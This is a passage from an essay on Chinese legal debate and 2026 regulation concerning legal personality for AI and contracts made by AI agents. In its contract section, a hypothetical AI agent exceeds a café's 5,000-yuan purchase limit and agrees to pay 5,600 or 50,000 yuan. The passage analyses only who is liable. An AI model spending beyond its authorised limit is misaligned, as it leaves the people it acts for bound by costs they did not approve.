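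Shi then tries to show that a legislature could draft the rules. A robot would become a new kind of civil subject, a person with limited rights, but would remain entirely its owner's property. Compulsory insurance would cover its victims. The legislature would also need a standard of intelligence, which Shi does not define. Shi does say that robots should first be in wide use and already be replacing people in many civil transactions. This condition concerns society rather than the individual machine, so a single robot in a laboratory might have will capacity without giving Shi a reason to legislate.

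Shi then asks whether legal personality for AI is needed to solve two practical problems. One is copyright in poems, pictures and other works that AI produces. Shi finds that most scholars who want to protect such works would do so without making the AI a person. Some would consider how far the work depended on a human being, and others only whether it differs enough from existing works. Shi would treat the work as the creative act of a person who used a program as a tool.

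Chinese courts have since taken a similar approach in copyright cases, looking at what the human had done. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* (2026), a guide for lawyers, reports that the Beijing Internet Court recognised copyright in AI-generated images where the user had enough creative control, for instance through prompts and settings. Courts in Suzhou and Shanghai refused it where they found too little human contribution.

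The other problem is harm by self-driving cars. Shi had apparently found nobody who relied on AI personality here, although Xu Zhongyuan's idea of instrumental personality can be applied to cars. The following proposals do not require the car to be a person. One covered cars that drive themselves but may prompt the driver to take over. The driver is liable for a crash if he ignores the prompt, and the manufacturer is liable for a defective product if the car should have given one and did not. Some scholars would never blame the driver. Others feared that so much liability would discourage manufacturers from selling such cars. There were also several proposals for compulsory insurance.

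Shi concludes that legal personality for AI is possible but not urgent, and that the choice depends on whether it would serve human interests better. Shi thinks scholars should still work out the theory in case a legislature wants it.

The two examples show that the law can manage without AI persons, but not that it should. Merchants could trade through partnerships before companies were easy to form, yet companies still proved worth having. Settling the matter by Shi's own standard would require comparing what each solution costs and how well it compensates victims, which Shi does not do.

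### Are these invented problems?

Liu Yanhong (刘艳红), a law professor at Southeast University in Nanjing, thought that much of the discussion should not be taking place. In *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* ("A critique of anti-intellectualism in AI legal research", 2019), Liu accuses legal scholars of sticking the AI label on ordinary machines and inventing problems to write about. Some had started from the death of a worker at a Volkswagen factory in 2015, which they called a killing by a robot, although the machine was only running an automatic routine. Others discussed theft from cash machines as a problem of the AI age, even though China's first cash machine dates from 1987. Liu also considered Sophia's Saudi citizenship a publicity stunt that raised no real legal question.

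This part of the charge largely does not apply to Peng and Chen. Their argument, as Shi reports it, does not depend on Sophia or on any claim about what machines could already do. Requiring will capacity also excludes the factory machine and the cash machine because, much as Liu Yanhong argues, repeating a process automatically is different from making one's own choices.

Liu Yanhong also objects that if lawyers should prepare for every conceivable legal subject, they might as well write rules for aliens. This objection is harder to answer, because a conditional argument can be sound and still be useless if nothing ever meets its conditions. Liu adds that a machine with its own will and more intelligence than people would hardly accept a legal framework drawn up by today's lawyers.

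How much this weakens Peng and Chen's argument depends on what an AI must be able to do to have will capacity. A registration office does seem an odd response to a machine beyond human control, but if an AI can have will capacity without being beyond human control, there is more reason to discuss such an office early.

Liu Yanhong also asks whether developers would need an AI's consent before altering its program. This question raises a difficulty for Peng and Chen, because an owner who can rewrite the algorithms could remove the will capacity on which the legal status depends. Shareholders can dissolve a company, so this power need not rule out legal personality. But the statute would have to specify who may use it and what then happens to the AI agent's debts.

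Liu Yanhong objects that insurance or a fund for AI still makes human property liable, not the AI's own. The same could be said of a company's starting capital. But the objection does show that meeting the property condition proves little about an AI agent, since any agent could meet it if somebody else paid.

### Contracts made by AI agents

Shi expected robots to take over purchasing and similar work, but did not test whether the law could deal with that without AI persons. Guo's 2018 proposal left unclear who would pay when a care robot went beyond its instructions. In *代理视域下人工智能体缔约研究* ("A study on contract formation by artificial intelligence agent from perspective of agency"), Guo (2024) answers that an AI agent would have limited legal personality and count as the agent of the person who set it up and used it. If it did something unexpected, that person would normally bear the risk,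 unless the result left the two sides' interests badly unbalanced or was obviously unfair.

Suppose a café tells an AI agent to buy a coffee machine for at most 5,000 yuan, and the agent agrees to pay 5,600. Under Guo's rule, the café would have to pay. If the agent had agreed to 50,000 yuan for the same machine, the café could probably get out of the contract.

Under ordinary agency law, by contrast, a principal is not normally bound when a human buyer exceeds the authority given, unless the principal approves the purchase or the seller had good reason to believe in the authority. If neither applies, the seller may claim against the buyer. Guo presumably reverses this because an AI agent would have nothing to pay with. The result is a kind of legal personality that does not require property, which Peng and Chen would not allow. Will capacity also matters less, because Guo would judge the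 contract mainly by how the parties' statements appear from outside.

*确立人工智能法律主体地位的再思考* rejects the agency theory as inconsistent and prefers guardianship. The choice could matter in practice because, under the rules for older children, a purchase beyond the child's understanding needs the guardian's approval. If a court applied these rules to the café's AI agent, the café might be able to refuse even the order for 5,600 yuan, and sellers would have reason to avoid dealing with AI agents.

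Zhai (2026), in *Autonomous systems*, denies that a special regime is necessary. Zhai accepts that autonomous systems can make and carry out contractual decisions without direct human intervention, but argues that existing contract law is flexible enough to deal with their legal status, the validity of the contracts they form, and their unexpected outputs.

Chinese law supports this, at least for the simpler case. Under the E-Commerce Law, in force since 2019, a contract made through an automatic information system binds the party that uses the system. The café would therefore owe the 5,600 yuan, as it would under Guo's rule, and the AI agent would not need to be a person.

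The order for 50,000 yuan is harder. The Civil Code lets a court cancel a contract made under a serious misunderstanding. A court can also cancel an obviously unfair contract if one side exploited the other's distress or poor judgement. The seller may not have exploited anybody, and the café did not misunderstand the price, because nobody at the café had seen it. A court might stretch one of these rules to cover the case. Guo's exception would be clearer, but a legislature could enact it without giving AI agents legal personality.

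Zhai therefore has the stronger argument as long as the agent has an identifiable user or owner. Guo's design also depends on such a person, because that person pays. If an AI agent traded without one, neither solution would help the seller much, and whether the agent had assets of its own would matter a good deal.

### Chinese law in late 2026

China has no general AI law and no binding rules specific to AI agents, according to Legal 500. In the country's first case on AI "hallucination" (false output that looks plausible), the Hangzhou Internet Court held that AI systems do not have legal personality under current law. It classed generative AI as a service rather than a product, so the provider is liable only if it was at fault, whereas a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even without fault. A delivery robot is a physical product, so its manufacturer could still face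 the stricter rule.

On May 8, 2026, China's Cyberspace Administration, National Development and Reform Commission and Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued implementation opinions on AI agents, as reported in Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). The text, in the translation published by Sinocism, a newsletter on China, defines agents as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act autonomously, and calls them "an important form of artificial intelligence products and services". In 2018, Guo took AI out of the class of objects because of its autonomy. The regulators include autonomy in their definition but still class AI agents as products and services.

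The opinions divide decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's authorisation, and those the agent may make alone. Users are to keep final control over key decisions. But the opinions are a policy document, and Legal 500 thinks the existing rules are poorly equipped to allocate liability when users lose control. New national technical documents cover how agents from different developers identify themselves to one another. Yang Qingwang and Zhang Lei wanted identity numbers for AI as part of a scheme of legal personality, but AI agents can evidently have identities without legal personality.

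Other measures put the duties on businesses. In July the Cyberspace Administration published a revised draft of the *Measures for the Administration of Internet Information Services* (互联网信息服务管理办法) for comment. Article 8 forbids anyone to provide such a service without the telecommunications authority's approval. The draft also makes service providers responsible for managing accounts, published information and emergencies. In 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026), Wang Limei, a professor at China University of Political Science and Law, counted agents among the forms internet information services now take.

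The industry ministry followed on November 6 with a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices that come with agents installed. According to Xinhua, the notice sets requirements for agents' permissions, data security, users' rights and how agents carry out tasks. It also calls for risk assessments, and for app developers to declare whether they consent to agents using their apps. Before upgrading an agent online, companies must have a plan, submit it to experts for assessment and seek opinions.

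人民网's *AI观察｜手机里预装的智能体，要“持证上岗”了* (2026) describes preinstalled agents as needing to be "licensed for work" (持证上岗). The approval system is for devices, although the phrase makes the agents sound like employees. Science and Technology Daily (科技日报) reported that 20 organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched a voluntary pact that same month on trust and connections between agents.

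More general legislation may follow. The State Council's 2026 plan calls for faster work on a comprehensive AI law, but Legal 500 reports no known official draft. Legal 500 describes two proposals by academics, one with a dedicated regulator and licences for high-risk AI, the other with fuller rules on liability. Neither description mentions legal personality for AI agents.
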